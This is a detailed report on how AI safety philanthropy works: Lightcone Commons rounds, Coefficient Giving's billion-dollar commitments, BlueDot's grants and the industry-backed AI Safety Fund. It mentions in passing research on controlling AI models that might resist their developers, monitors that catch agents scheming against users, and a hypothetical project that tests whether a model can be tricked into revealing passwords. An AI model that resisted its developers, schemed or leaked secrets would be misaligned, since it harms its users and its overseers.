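Teams that can't wait for a round may be able to get money from a direct grantor, who can make grants immediately from a budget that a donor provides. If a direct grantor gives the engineers $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round assigns to them goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round assigns them nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less to give unless a donor refills the budget. Direct granting is simpler than the speculators' system, but a direct grant doesn't qualify a team for the main round.

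Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants. The platform receives 3%, and each evaluator receives 2% of the money they direct. On a $45 million round, the full fee would be $2.25 million, of which fifteen evaluators would share $900,000, or $60,000 each on average. Actual fees will be lower, because large donors get a discount and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, pays none. Paying evaluators makes it easier for busy people to give the work enough time. But evaluators earn more when they attract more of the donors' money, so they have a financial reason to recommend what donors already like.

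Habryka also takes a different position on vetoes, in that no donor or evaluator can block a grant that another donor wants to make. Habryka may refuse to process a payment, but the donor can then send the money directly. A project that SFC would turn away as inflammatory could therefore get money here if one donor were willing.

Habryka has a great deal of power over who evaluates, because anyone whom a donor doesn't bring in needs his personal invitation. He is also an evaluator himself. At least one evaluator, who describes their approach in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, joined with a private donor's backing. They prefer to fund people they have already seen do good work, and they are wary of conventional field-building, especially when it mainly supplies staff to AI companies. The Warsaw engineers would need to show this evaluator that their students were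 unlikely to go to work for those companies.

At launch, Habryka expected the first round to total $15 million to $25 million, including $10 million from Tallinn if other donors matched it and about $5 million from Moskovitz. By November the platform expected to grant about $45 million. The platform no longer discloses amounts for most donors, so outsiders can't tell who supplied the increase.

Applications closed on 23 August, and Habryka had aimed to announce recommendations around 23 October. The donors appear to have made their decisions, since Manifold Markets announced on 1 November that they had jointly granted it $275,000. According to Manifund, Lightcone Commons had not published a total or a list of grantees as of that day. The platform originally planned to run a round every three months and now aims for one every month. Its second round is due to close in mid-December, and Habryka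 hopes to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks in early 2027.

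## Coefficient Giving: foundation grants at large scale

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about sixteen times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round. Full-time staff choose the grants, and most of the money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's support can let a team grow very quickly, and applicants it turns down will struggle to find a similar sum elsewhere.

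### An adviser and its main donors

Tuna and Moskovitz started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. It partnered with GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends some to donors. According to GiveWell (2017), their joint project, Open Philanthropy, became an independent organisation in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as it began to look for more donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Coefficient Giving would offer free advice to anyone who wanted to give away a significant amount.

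Coefficient Giving operates like a foundation, but its staff recommend grants that several other bodies pay. Its *Our Structure* page lists these bodies as including the Good Ventures Foundation, a public charity, donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend gifts) and a social welfare organisation, which American law allows to do more political work than a charity. The staff who investigate and recommend grants work for a separate company. Its board includes the largest donors, Tuna, who chairs it, and Moskovitz, as well as the chief executive, Alexander Berger, and GiveWell's co-founder, Elie Hassenfeld.

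In late 2025, Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. At that rate, the combined $21 billion would last more than ten years even without investment returns.

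Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). But The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that outside donors' earlier gifts had gone mostly to global health. AI safety groups therefore probably depend on Good Ventures more than the overall figures suggest.

### How staff approve a grant

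A grant can start with an application, a renewal request or an idea from the staff. Manifund reports that most grants come from the staff's own research.

Suppose the Warsaw engineers, whose courses now run in three cities, ask for their $4 million renewal. One grantmaker, the primary investigator, studies their results, plans and budget. The investigator may also suggest asking for more money, since Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider higher salaries and more computing power. If the investigator recommends the grant, one other person typically has to approve it. One of the legal entities then pays the engineers.

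Staff simplified this process in the spring of 2026. They shortened investigations, let people closer to each case make more of the decisions, and removed steps that caused delay. The changes helped most with grants clearly above the bar, the minimum good per dollar that staff expect from a grant. The technical safety team had already changed its approval process for a call for proposals in 2025.

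The new process can be fast. Staff took 12 days to approve the first $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians. Because he has a Fields Medal, an investigator could skip many of the questions they would ask about a stranger, and because the grant was an initial one, the funder could stop if the plan went badly. Most applicants have no comparable credential, so they can't infer much from his case about how long they will wait.

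The open call for field-building projects seems to have slowed. In 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to make most decisions within eight weeks, but by November 2026 Manifund gave the limit as three months. Staff may often answer sooner, but a new team has to plan for the longer wait.

### Calls for new projects

Coefficient Giving calls field-building "capacity-building". Its open call covers courses, mentorship, events, local groups, media, career advice and shared offices. Open Philanthropy listed ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps around the world, among its past grantees. University groups apply through a separate page. Staff may redirect a proposal to another team if it fits better there.

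The Warsaw engineers' first course would have fitted this call well, because one of Open Philanthropy's hypothetical examples was an online course for software engineers who want to improve the security of leading AI models. Open Philanthropy also thought that training in this area might be relatively neglected. The call accepts individuals, part-time projects and small requests, so the engineers could have asked for $25,000. They would probably have heard sooner from BlueDot, which took over Coefficient Giving's career grants in September 2026.

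Project Tailwind, which opened on 9 September 2026, is for people who want to found something larger. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding.

| Level | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9–18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18–36 months | Launch and expand an organisation |
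| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | not given | Back a world-class founding team or expand a proven organisation |

Founders first express interest, and staff invite the promising ones to send a proposal. The strongest may go straight to a short pitch meeting, after which staff aim to decide and pay quickly. A team can get pre-seed money before it has a legal entity, but for a seed grant it needs either a legal entity or a charity willing to host it. Companies can apply too, though Coefficient Giving expects to fund only those that are public benefit corporations, whose legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit.

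Tailwind will not suit everyone, since its smallest grants are eight times what the engineers needed for their pilot. It also uses software to reject submissions that appear to be AI-generated, and its staff don't expect to answer every submission. Founders who used AI to polish their English could therefore be rejected without being told.

Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders who haven't applied. Its *About Project Tailwind* describes a talent scout programme, direct outreach, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. These methods could bring in people from outside the field, although scouts and referrers will probably start with people they already know.

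### More than $1 billion in commitments

Much of the growth in Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025 came from technical research. According to Coefficient Giving, its technical safety team's giving more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants. The yearly total for technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. If those totals include all of the technical safety team's giving, funding for security and field-building grew by about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million.

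Berger hadn't counted on the jump to more than $1 billion in 2026. In March he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. The speed of AI progress was one reason for giving more sooner. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. It argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because hiring and planning take time.

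Its largest AI safety grant is the $160 million for Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. Coefficient Giving has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI models that might resist their developers, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Along with Tsimerman's $10 million, these grants total about $308 million.

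Big grants also save staff time. The Resolution money could have paid for 800 pre-seed grants of $200,000. If one person spent a week investigating each, the work would take about sixteen years.

The $1 billion is a total of commitments, so grantees will not spend all of it in 2026. Redwood's grant comes to about $35 million a year and Epoch's to about $23 million. Outsiders can't check most of the total. By November, the two public lists that Manifund consulted showed about $287 million for 2026, some of it for other catastrophic risks, and left out the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman.

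A grantee that expands this much also becomes harder for other funders to rescue. Epoch's new grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, so its yearly support is now at least 2.7 times its earlier level. If Coefficient Giving stopped paying, Epoch would have to replace more each year than Schmidt Sciences was expected to give to all AI safety work in 2026.

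### Whether grantmakers are the bottleneck

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, argued that the field had too few people to direct the money available. He thought a new grantmaker could plausibly direct more than $100 million in their first year. He wrote that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

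Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and sometimes evaluates applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo Research and METR, which study or test AI models; MATS, a training programme; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He said he hadn't thought the list through carefully.

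Alexander also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time evaluators who spend a month or two on a round and give millions to groups like these. They mostly use common sense to judge whether a group is good and short of money. He argued that if this is easy and works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it is so hard that part-timers do more harm than good, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop.

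Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. The table adds whether hiring another grantmaker would help in each case.

| Reason for the gap | Would another grantmaker help? |
|---|---|
| The group wants more of its money from other donors, which is harder to find | Only by finding or advising those donors |
| It could use more money, but not well enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar | No |
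| It needs more soon after its last grant, and staff can't recheck every grantee every few months | Yes |
| It is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion | Yes |

He added that Alexander's information might be out of date, since a group could have just won a large grant without outsiders knowing. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year.

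The reply explains how such gaps can exist, but Muehlhauser chose not to discuss individual groups, so readers couldn't tell which reasons applied to the five. If the first two reasons explain most of the gaps, hiring more grantmakers will do little to close them.

The second reason does show that Alexander's choice was too narrow. Suppose Coefficient Giving's bar is 10 units of good per $1,000 and extra money for the five groups would produce 7. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would do good by supporting them, and Coefficient Giving could reasonably save its money for something better.

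However, a grant may do less good if the money is saved for later. If a year's delay cuts the value of a 10-unit grant to 6, Coefficient Giving would do better to make the 7-unit grant now. (All these numbers are invented.) The more urgent it thinks the work is, the more willing it should be to make quick grants with money that its staff would otherwise have no time to place. Muehlhauser didn't settle this point in his reply.

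He wanted more staff, even though part-time evaluators can give money away quickly, because he expected new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. In active grantmaking, staff identify an important gap, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, then outline a project to fill it, recruit a founder and help the founder start. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, mainly chooses among applications.

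This work takes far more staff time per dollar, but Coefficient Giving believes the later results can justify the effort. Berger thinks many of its best grants were far above the bar once staff had found a founder or helped to create an organisation. Reading applications faster would not have produced those grants. But active grantmaking is only a partial answer to Alexander, because a few staff could make quick grants to known organisations while the others looked for founders.

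By a rough estimate, Coefficient Giving has far more staff time per dollar than the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams. If each works 1,800 hours a year, they have about 77,000 hours for $1 billion, or one hour for every $13,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked its evaluators for about one hour for every $175,000. The real gap is smaller, because those evaluators worked longer than planned and relied on other people's knowledge of the applicants, while Coefficient Giving's hours include strategy and recruiting founders. Still, quick grants to known groups would take up very little of Coefficient Giving's staff time.

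Later events partly support both men. By September, Coefficient Giving reported that simpler procedures had let each grantmaker do much more, so procedures had been part of the bottleneck. It still said staff time was the main limit on its impact. In mid-October, however, its careers page listed no open roles. It had just finished a round of hiring, and Muehlhauser had explained that it needed more experienced managers before it could hire many junior people.

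He and Alexander also discussed who could do the job. Alexander had heard from a member of Muehlhauser's team that candidates needed perhaps six years of work experience. Muehlhauser disagreed and named four colleagues hired during or soon after university who had gone on to direct a lot of money. A reader replied that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. If recruiters mostly trust a few universities, the shortage is partly a result of where they look.

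Another commenter thought Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looked fairly terrible in hindsight and was a reason to be careful. According to Forbes India, Tuna and Moskovitz gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million through Good Ventures in 2017, when OpenAI was emphasizing safety. Faster approvals will leave less time to question grants like this, though a longer investigation might not have predicted what OpenAI became.

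### Work that Good Ventures would not fund

Good Ventures can decline a grant that Coefficient Giving's staff admire. Benjamin Todd saw the effects as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund before the 2025 renaming. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
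- research on whether AI systems can be sentient, and other questions that remain even if AI does what people intend
- the rationality community, including the forum LessWrong
- outreach to secondary-school pupils

Other groups received little or no money from Good Ventures for different reasons. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to seem to be under American influence, and the law bars foundations from funding political campaigns. Staff also judged some research too weak to fund, though Todd thought they could be wrong about some of it.

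He guessed that groups in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Because so many of them were applying to the same few funders, he estimated that to get a grant in his round they had to promise 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as groups that Good Ventures would consider.

Coefficient Giving told outside donors that it could typically recommend grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants. It was trying to attract those donors, so it had a reason to describe the opportunities favourably. But the claim also implies that Good Ventures was passing up, or couldn't fully fund, some of the best grants its adviser had found.

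The list is out of date. Todd noted that METR had received no recent money from Open Philanthropy, but Coefficient Giving now supports it. Moskovitz also pays for recommendations by independent evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, who can back work that Good Ventures might not choose. A new group still can't rely on an old list or on one sympathetic grantmaker, because the donors can change their minds.

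In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna argued that donors can take more risks than governments and businesses because they don't answer to voters or shareholders. That freedom let her and Moskovitz fund AI safety years before it was popular, but also stop funding fields where grantees had come to rely on their money.

In his 2025 letter, Berger also warned that a funder with detailed plans of its own can end up treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Active grantmaking makes this more likely, because a founder hired to carry out a funder's idea may hesitate to change it. Project Tailwind publishes a list of organisations it would like to fund, but Coefficient Giving says it also wants founders with better ideas. Nobody can yet tell how often Coefficient Giving will fund an idea that conflicts with its own strategy.

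### How one donor's dollar can unlock another

A simple formula describes the limits that many grantees set on Good Ventures' share of their income. Suppose a group has raised *E* dollars elsewhere and will accept no more than a share *s* of its income from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures gives *G*, the group's rule is

*G* ≤ *s*(*G* + *E*), which means *G* ≤ *sE* ÷ (1 − *s*).

Each extra dollar from another donor then lets the group accept *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) more dollars from Good Ventures. This works like a match, even though Good Ventures hasn't promised one. Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. The table shows the effect for a group that has raised $300,000 from other donors.

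| Largest share from Good Ventures | Most it can accept | Total income | Unlocked by one more outside dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $75,000 | $375,000 | $0.25 |
| 40% | $200,000 | $500,000 | $0.67 |
| 50% | $300,000 | $600,000 | $1.00 |
| 80% | $1,200,000 | $1,500,000 | $4.00 |

Coefficient Giving estimates that an outside dollar unlocks about one dollar, which is consistent with a limit near 50%. GiveWell has a stricter rule, capping support for its operations from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving at 20% of its operating expenses. By contrast, Todd found that groups able to take Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from it. A stricter limit protects a group better but means each outside dollar unlocks less.

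The match also stops once the group has enough money. Suppose the Warsaw engineers need $500,000 and accept at most half from Good Ventures. Until they have raised $250,000 elsewhere, each outside dollar lets them accept one more from Good Ventures. If they raise $300,000 elsewhere, they need only $200,000 from Good Ventures. The last $50,000 makes them more independent but doesn't increase their budget.

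Even before that point, the match applies only if Good Ventures wants to give as much as the group will accept. The unlocked money may also be money that another grantee would have received. An outside donor can claim the most credit when the money would otherwise have gone unspent, which Muehlhauser says often happens when staff are short of time.

The field doesn't have enough other funding for every grantee to get at least half its income from sources other than Coefficient Giving. Manifund's estimates for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. If every grantee accepted at most half its income from Coefficient Giving, it could give no more than the $850 million that other funders give. About $250 million of that is the OpenAI Foundation's expected giving, which some groups would refuse. Without it, the limit falls to about $600 million. Coefficient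 Giving can therefore keep growing at this pace only if some grantees accept most of their money from it or other funders grow too.

### Giving away the shares

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures also invest in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. Many AI policies could change the value of these companies, so the investments could give the funders a financial interest in what the policy groups they support recommend.

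For example, suppose Good Ventures owned $20 million of shares in a company that audits AI models and also funded a think tank that wanted a law requiring such audits. The law might double the value of the shares. Even if the think tank had reached its view honestly, opponents could argue that its funder stood to make $20 million.

On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that, by default, the funders would keep no stake in such companies. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. In the example, the charity would then own the extra $20 million. According to Manifund, the charity reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, although the shares' value is uncertain.

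The rule removes the most direct conflict of interest, in which a funder's own shares rise because of policies it paid others to promote. But it also means that returns from a successful Coefficient Giving investment, unlike those from the tactical fund's investments, will pay for bed nets rather than new AI safety grants.

A less direct financial interest could remain because the same donors already support the charity. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a $276 million grant to the charity, with $212 million from Good Ventures and the rest from GiveWell. Suppose Good Ventures planned to give another $200 million, but the charity then made $150 million from donated shares. If Good Ventures cut its gift to $50 million, it would save $150 million, as much as if it had kept the profit itself. To avoid this, Good Ventures would have to decide how much to give the charity without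 considering the value of the shares.

The rule also doesn't undo Moskovitz's earlier investment in Anthropic. Forbes India reported that he and Tuna moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 to dispel any impression of a conflict. It valued the stake at about $500 million in November 2025. Forbes India also reported that neither the couple nor their foundation owned a stake in OpenAI.

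The argument continued in September 2026, when the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares helped fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the allegation without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit, and Berger wrote that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving. If the replies are right, the couple don't gain personally from the shares, but a rise in Anthropic's value could still give their charities more to spend.

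Giving away shares in individual companies can't remove a wider exposure to AI either. If Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI's success, as Chen suspects, a policy that slowed the whole industry could shrink the fortune that pays for Coefficient Giving's grants, even if Good Ventures owned no shares in the companies it had backed.

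## BlueDot Impact: a training charity that passes on small grants

BlueDot Impact makes the kind of small grants that Coefficient Giving, one of its main backers, has little staff time for. Until 2026, grants were a minor addition to BlueDot's free courses on AI safety and biosecurity. According to Manifund, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, all but 27 of them that year. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away about as much in its busiest year, but in only 263 grants.

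### From course expenses to open grants

BlueDot grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and taught its first AI safety course, with 400 participants, a year later. It has now trained more than 10,000 people, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*.

BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants began as a way to cover the costs of course projects. Under the rules in *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, only current course participants and facilitators, who lead the discussions, could apply. BlueDot would pay to host an app or buy a good microphone for a YouTube channel, but not usually for a laptop or the applicant's own time.

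The first 77 grants came to just over $50,000, or about $650 each, and most paid for computing power and access to AI models. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and began to fund events and community-building. It explained in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* that some of its most valuable grants had not fitted the original purpose. It had made most of these grants only a few months earlier, so it can't have had much more than early signs of their value.

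The limit is now $20,000, and a grant can cover living costs. Opportunities for Youth's *BlueDot Impact Rapid Grants 2026* (2026) put the total at 88 grants and $91,000 on 22 April. From then until November, BlueDot made roughly 40 grants a week. Its staff list includes one Rapid Grants Lead. If that person handled all of these alone, they would have about an hour per grant, including time spent on rejected applications.

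### What each programme offers

The totals below come mainly from BlueDot Impact's *Grants* and are more recent than Manifund's.

| Programme | Size | Time to apply | Time to a decision | Awarded so far | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | 15 minutes | about 5 days | $4.3M in 1,359 grants | $3,200 |
| Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | 45 minutes | about 2 weeks | $5.3M in 84 grants | $63,000 |
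| Media Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | not given | about 4 weeks | $803,000 in 11 grants | $73,000 |
| Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | 45 minutes | about 4 weeks | $1.5M in 19 grants | $79,000 |
| Incubator Week | up to $200,000 | an application, then five days in San Francisco | up to 2 weeks | not given | not given |

BlueDot's overall total, $12.6 million, is slightly higher than the sum of these rows, perhaps because it includes money for incubator teams.

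Few grantees receive close to the overall average of $7,200. Rapid Grants, which are very small, make up 92% of the grants in the table but 36% of the money. Most of BlueDot's money goes to about a hundred people and projects, with the 84 career grants accounting for 45% of the total.

The short form for Rapid Grants saves applicants a lot of time. BlueDot's grant pages give no acceptance rates, but even if only one application in twenty succeeded, applicants would together spend five hours per funded project. The earlier estimate for the grantmaking.ai round, which assumed a five-hour form, was 88 hours.

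Career grants involve more checking. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, staff first decide whether the request suits the programme. They may then look at the applicant's work, contact a reference or ask an expert, and they interview some applicants. Grantees must work on the transition full time and report weekly. If they find a full-time job before the grant ends, they return the remaining money.

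Incubator Week is mainly for pairs who are considering founding an organisation together. They spend five days developing an idea, calling experts and testing whether they work well as a team, then ask BlueDot for money. The first one, held in London with seven participants, led to a £50,000 grant for Exona, a company that prices the risks of AI models. BlueDot's *Announcing Incubator Week v2* argued that training people was not enough, because the field also had too few organisations for them to join.

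BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* reports that the incubator's 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from other funders. Some might have raised the money without the incubator. In late 2025, BlueDot's *Startup studio* reported that the course supplying the incubator's participants had attracted 15 founders who had each already raised at least $1 million, and that BlueDot had invited a handful of them to an incubator week.

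### One applicant, three grants

Suppose one of the Warsaw engineers, Marta, takes BlueDot's technical course before she and her colleague start their own. For her project, she wants to test how easily an attacker can trick an AI model into revealing passwords, and she needs $400 for model access. She fills in the Rapid Grants form in 15 minutes and gets a yes five days later. After she submits a claim, BlueDot pays her in a single payment. She sends a short report within 60 days of finishing.

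She and her colleague now want $25,000 to teach thirty people in Warsaw. That is above the Rapid Grants limit, so they would normally apply for a Seed Grant and wait about four weeks. If they cut their own pay and asked for $20,000, they could use the shorter Rapid Grants form and probably hear within a week. A free classroom is on offer only until the end of the month, so they might well ask for less than they need.

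If they take the smaller grant and the course goes well, they can apply for a Seed Grant of $150,000 to cover the first year of a new organisation. By then BlueDot will have seen Marta finish two projects, having risked first $400 and then $20,000 to learn something about her. A funder meeting the engineers for the first time would have only their proposal and references.

BlueDot also offers to introduce Seed Grant recipients to later funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. The maximum Seed Grant is $200,000, which is also the minimum for Coefficient Giving's pre-seed grants.

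### Why Coefficient Giving handed over its career grants

Coefficient Giving used to pay for career changes directly. Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* records $6.76 million in such grants for 2022 to 2024. At its 2026 rate, Coefficient Giving commits that much to AI safety in less than two working days.

In May 2026, BlueDot and Coefficient Giving began evaluating applications together, with Coefficient Giving making the final decisions, according to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. On 4 September, BlueDot took over the programme and received a grant to support it.

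The main reason was probably that Coefficient Giving was short of staff time. A grantmaker directing $600,000 a week could spend only about half a day on an average $63,000 career grant. That might be enough to read the application and interview the applicant, but not to follow the grantee's progress for months. BlueDot can follow grantees' progress as part of its normal work with people entering the field.

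BlueDot gets money for grants, more applicants and a way to support its best students after a course ends. Applicants should get faster answers, since BlueDot replies in about two weeks and Coefficient Giving aimed to reply within six.

But people who want funding for a degree have lost an option, because Coefficient Giving paid for master's degrees and doctorates and BlueDot generally won't. Alexandra Souly, one of Coefficient Giving's success stories, was a software engineer at Microsoft who decided to change careers after taking a BlueDot course. A grant helped her quit her job and paid for a master's degree in machine learning, and she later joined the UK AI Security Institute. Under BlueDot's rules, someone in her position would have to ask for an exception.

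The old programme also took applicants from any country. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, the world's two most populous countries, so the handover closed this route to people there. Some may be able to use Coefficient Giving's general application instead.

Coefficient Giving wanted to fund people who couldn't find enough money elsewhere, or could get it only with heavy restrictions. BlueDot will also fund people who could change careers without its help, if the grant lets them start sooner or attempt something more ambitious. That suits an applicant who has savings but would otherwise study only in the evenings. It also means BlueDot will sometimes pay for a career change that would have happened a few months later anyway.

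### A new judge, but much of the same money

The three-year, $25.6 million grant from Good Ventures made up about three-quarters of the $34 million that BlueDot had raised by late 2025.

BlueDot's total funding has since reached $71 million, but the history on its website doesn't name the donors of the additional $37 million. Good Ventures' large grant makes up 36% of the total, and the true share is higher because Good Ventures' adviser also supported BlueDot in earlier years and gave it money for the career programme. The large grant works out at about $8.5 million a year. BlueDot has awarded more than that in grants, almost all in 2026, and also has courses and staff to pay for, so it must be using other money as well or spending the grant ahead of schedule.

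Because the grant is general support, BlueDot's staff can fund someone Coefficient Giving's staff would have turned down. The rules for Rapid Grants exclude party politics, illegal activities and anything outside BlueDot's charitable purposes, but not the subjects that Good Ventures stopped funding.

BlueDot will still have to renew its funding eventually. It grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year. As its staff grows, a large donor will be harder to replace, and BlueDot will have more reason to avoid grants that might upset one.

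For people changing careers, delegation may even have reduced the number of funders judging their applications. In the spring of 2026 both organisations offered career grants. To use invented numbers, suppose each had a 60% chance of accepting a certain strong applicant and decided independently. Applying to both would have given that applicant an 84% chance of at least one grant (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% from applying to one. In practice the difference was smaller, because the two funders probably agreed about many applicants and soon began evaluating them together.

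Applicants can also try other funders, such as Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations and offers career grants of up to $500,000. Applicants can request these grants only by email.

Delegation has therefore changed who makes the decisions more than whose money is spent. If Marta later wins a pre-seed grant from Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and Tuna may have helped to pay for her training, her first grants and her new organisation. Three sets of staff decisions would have led to that support, but all of it could disappear if the couple lost interest in AI safety.

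### Teaching and funding the same people

BlueDot has called two of its courses "our feeders" for Incubator Week. Grant applicants don't need to have taken a course, but according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, course participants, alumni, facilitators and active members of the field have a better chance. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* also lists an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco, planned for early 2027, with flights, housing and food included. A newcomer could therefore get their first understanding of AI risk, a place to live and their next year's income from one organisation.

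There is good reason to favour former students, because a teacher who has watched someone work for weeks knows much more about them than a stranger can learn from a 15-minute form. The courses are free and online, so people like the Warsaw engineers can become known to a funder without the mutual contacts that JueYan Zhang's grantees needed.

But when BlueDot assesses its own graduates for grants, it has a reason to see promise in borderline cases, because each graduate it funds is another example of a course that led to a career. The grants can also improve its record directly, since a graduate living on a career grant is working full time on AI safety even if no employer would hire them. This can't have inflated the record much so far, because even if all 84 career grantees were alumni, they would equal only about 8% of the nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni whom 80,000 Hours counted as working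 in the field.

Students who expect to apply for a grant may also become less willing to say that a course exaggerates one danger or ignores another, because BlueDot may soon be considering their application. This could happen even if BlueDot never punishes anyone for disagreeing.

BlueDot has also sometimes approached people and encouraged them to apply for funding for work they were already doing. This can help a good project grow, and BlueDot says it looks for a specific cost that is holding the work back. But a funder that seeks out its own alumni will tend to hear less about equally good projects run by strangers.

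BlueDot's grant pages don't address these concerns directly, though they describe partial safeguards, such as accepting outsiders, asking for reports and sometimes consulting references or experts on career grants. But BlueDot's staff decide when to consult anyone, and the same 20-person charity runs both the courses and the grants.

Publishing separate acceptance rates for alumni and outsiders would help show whether BlueDot favours its alumni, though a higher rate for alumni wouldn't prove favouritism, because the courses may have prepared them well. A better test would be to compare alumni and outsiders who only just received a grant. If the alumni went on to achieve less, BlueDot would probably be applying a lower standard to its own students.

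## Money from AI companies and the people who own them

BlueDot has a modest conflict of interest when it funds its own students. AI companies have a larger one when they pay people who test their products or want stricter laws for them, and some funders refuse their money for that reason. But these companies and their shareholders may soon have far more to give than Moskovitz and Tallinn, and new projects will increasingly have to decide whether to take their money.

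### The AI Safety Fund and its two managers

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside research on AI safety. They acted through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two American foundations, Packard and McGovern, also contributed. The companies had recently promised the White House that they would help outsiders find weaknesses in their systems, and the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* called the fund an important part of keeping that promise.

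An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the AI Safety Fund. Its advisory committee included both independent experts and experts from AI companies, so the companies had some say from the start. Meridian chose the first grantees by invitation and gave 12 of them a total of $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well AI models can help with practical problems in virus research.

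Meridian then opened the fund to applications. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) offered up to $500,000 for technical projects of a year or less. The Warsaw engineers' evening course would not have qualified. The document said that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticising them would not rule out a proposal. The fund contributed to field-building by paying for the work of independent testers, including small companies.

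In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. The fund told applicants that the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" was an advantage, but that connection is also the main reason to doubt the fund's independence. Member companies' fees pay for the Forum, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Company representatives also oversee it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them work in policy or public affairs.

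When Meridian managed the fund, company experts could advise on it, but Meridian did not report to their employers. The fund's current manager does. A researcher who wanted $400,000 to show that a member company's safety tests were worthless would have had good reason to apply under Meridian, but would have some reason to hesitate now.

The one round the Forum has completed shows no obvious favouritism. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees from more than 100 proposals. They include Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio, which is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Either project could embarrass a member company. But the applicants answered calls that Meridian wrote, and the Forum credits "a rigorous review process" without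 naming the reviewers. The list is therefore weak evidence of how the Forum would choose on its own.

The change of manager may also have slowed the round. Applications to the agent call closed on 31 January 2025, and the Forum made the awards that November. A nine-month wait is hard on a small research group, even when the average grant is about $473,000.

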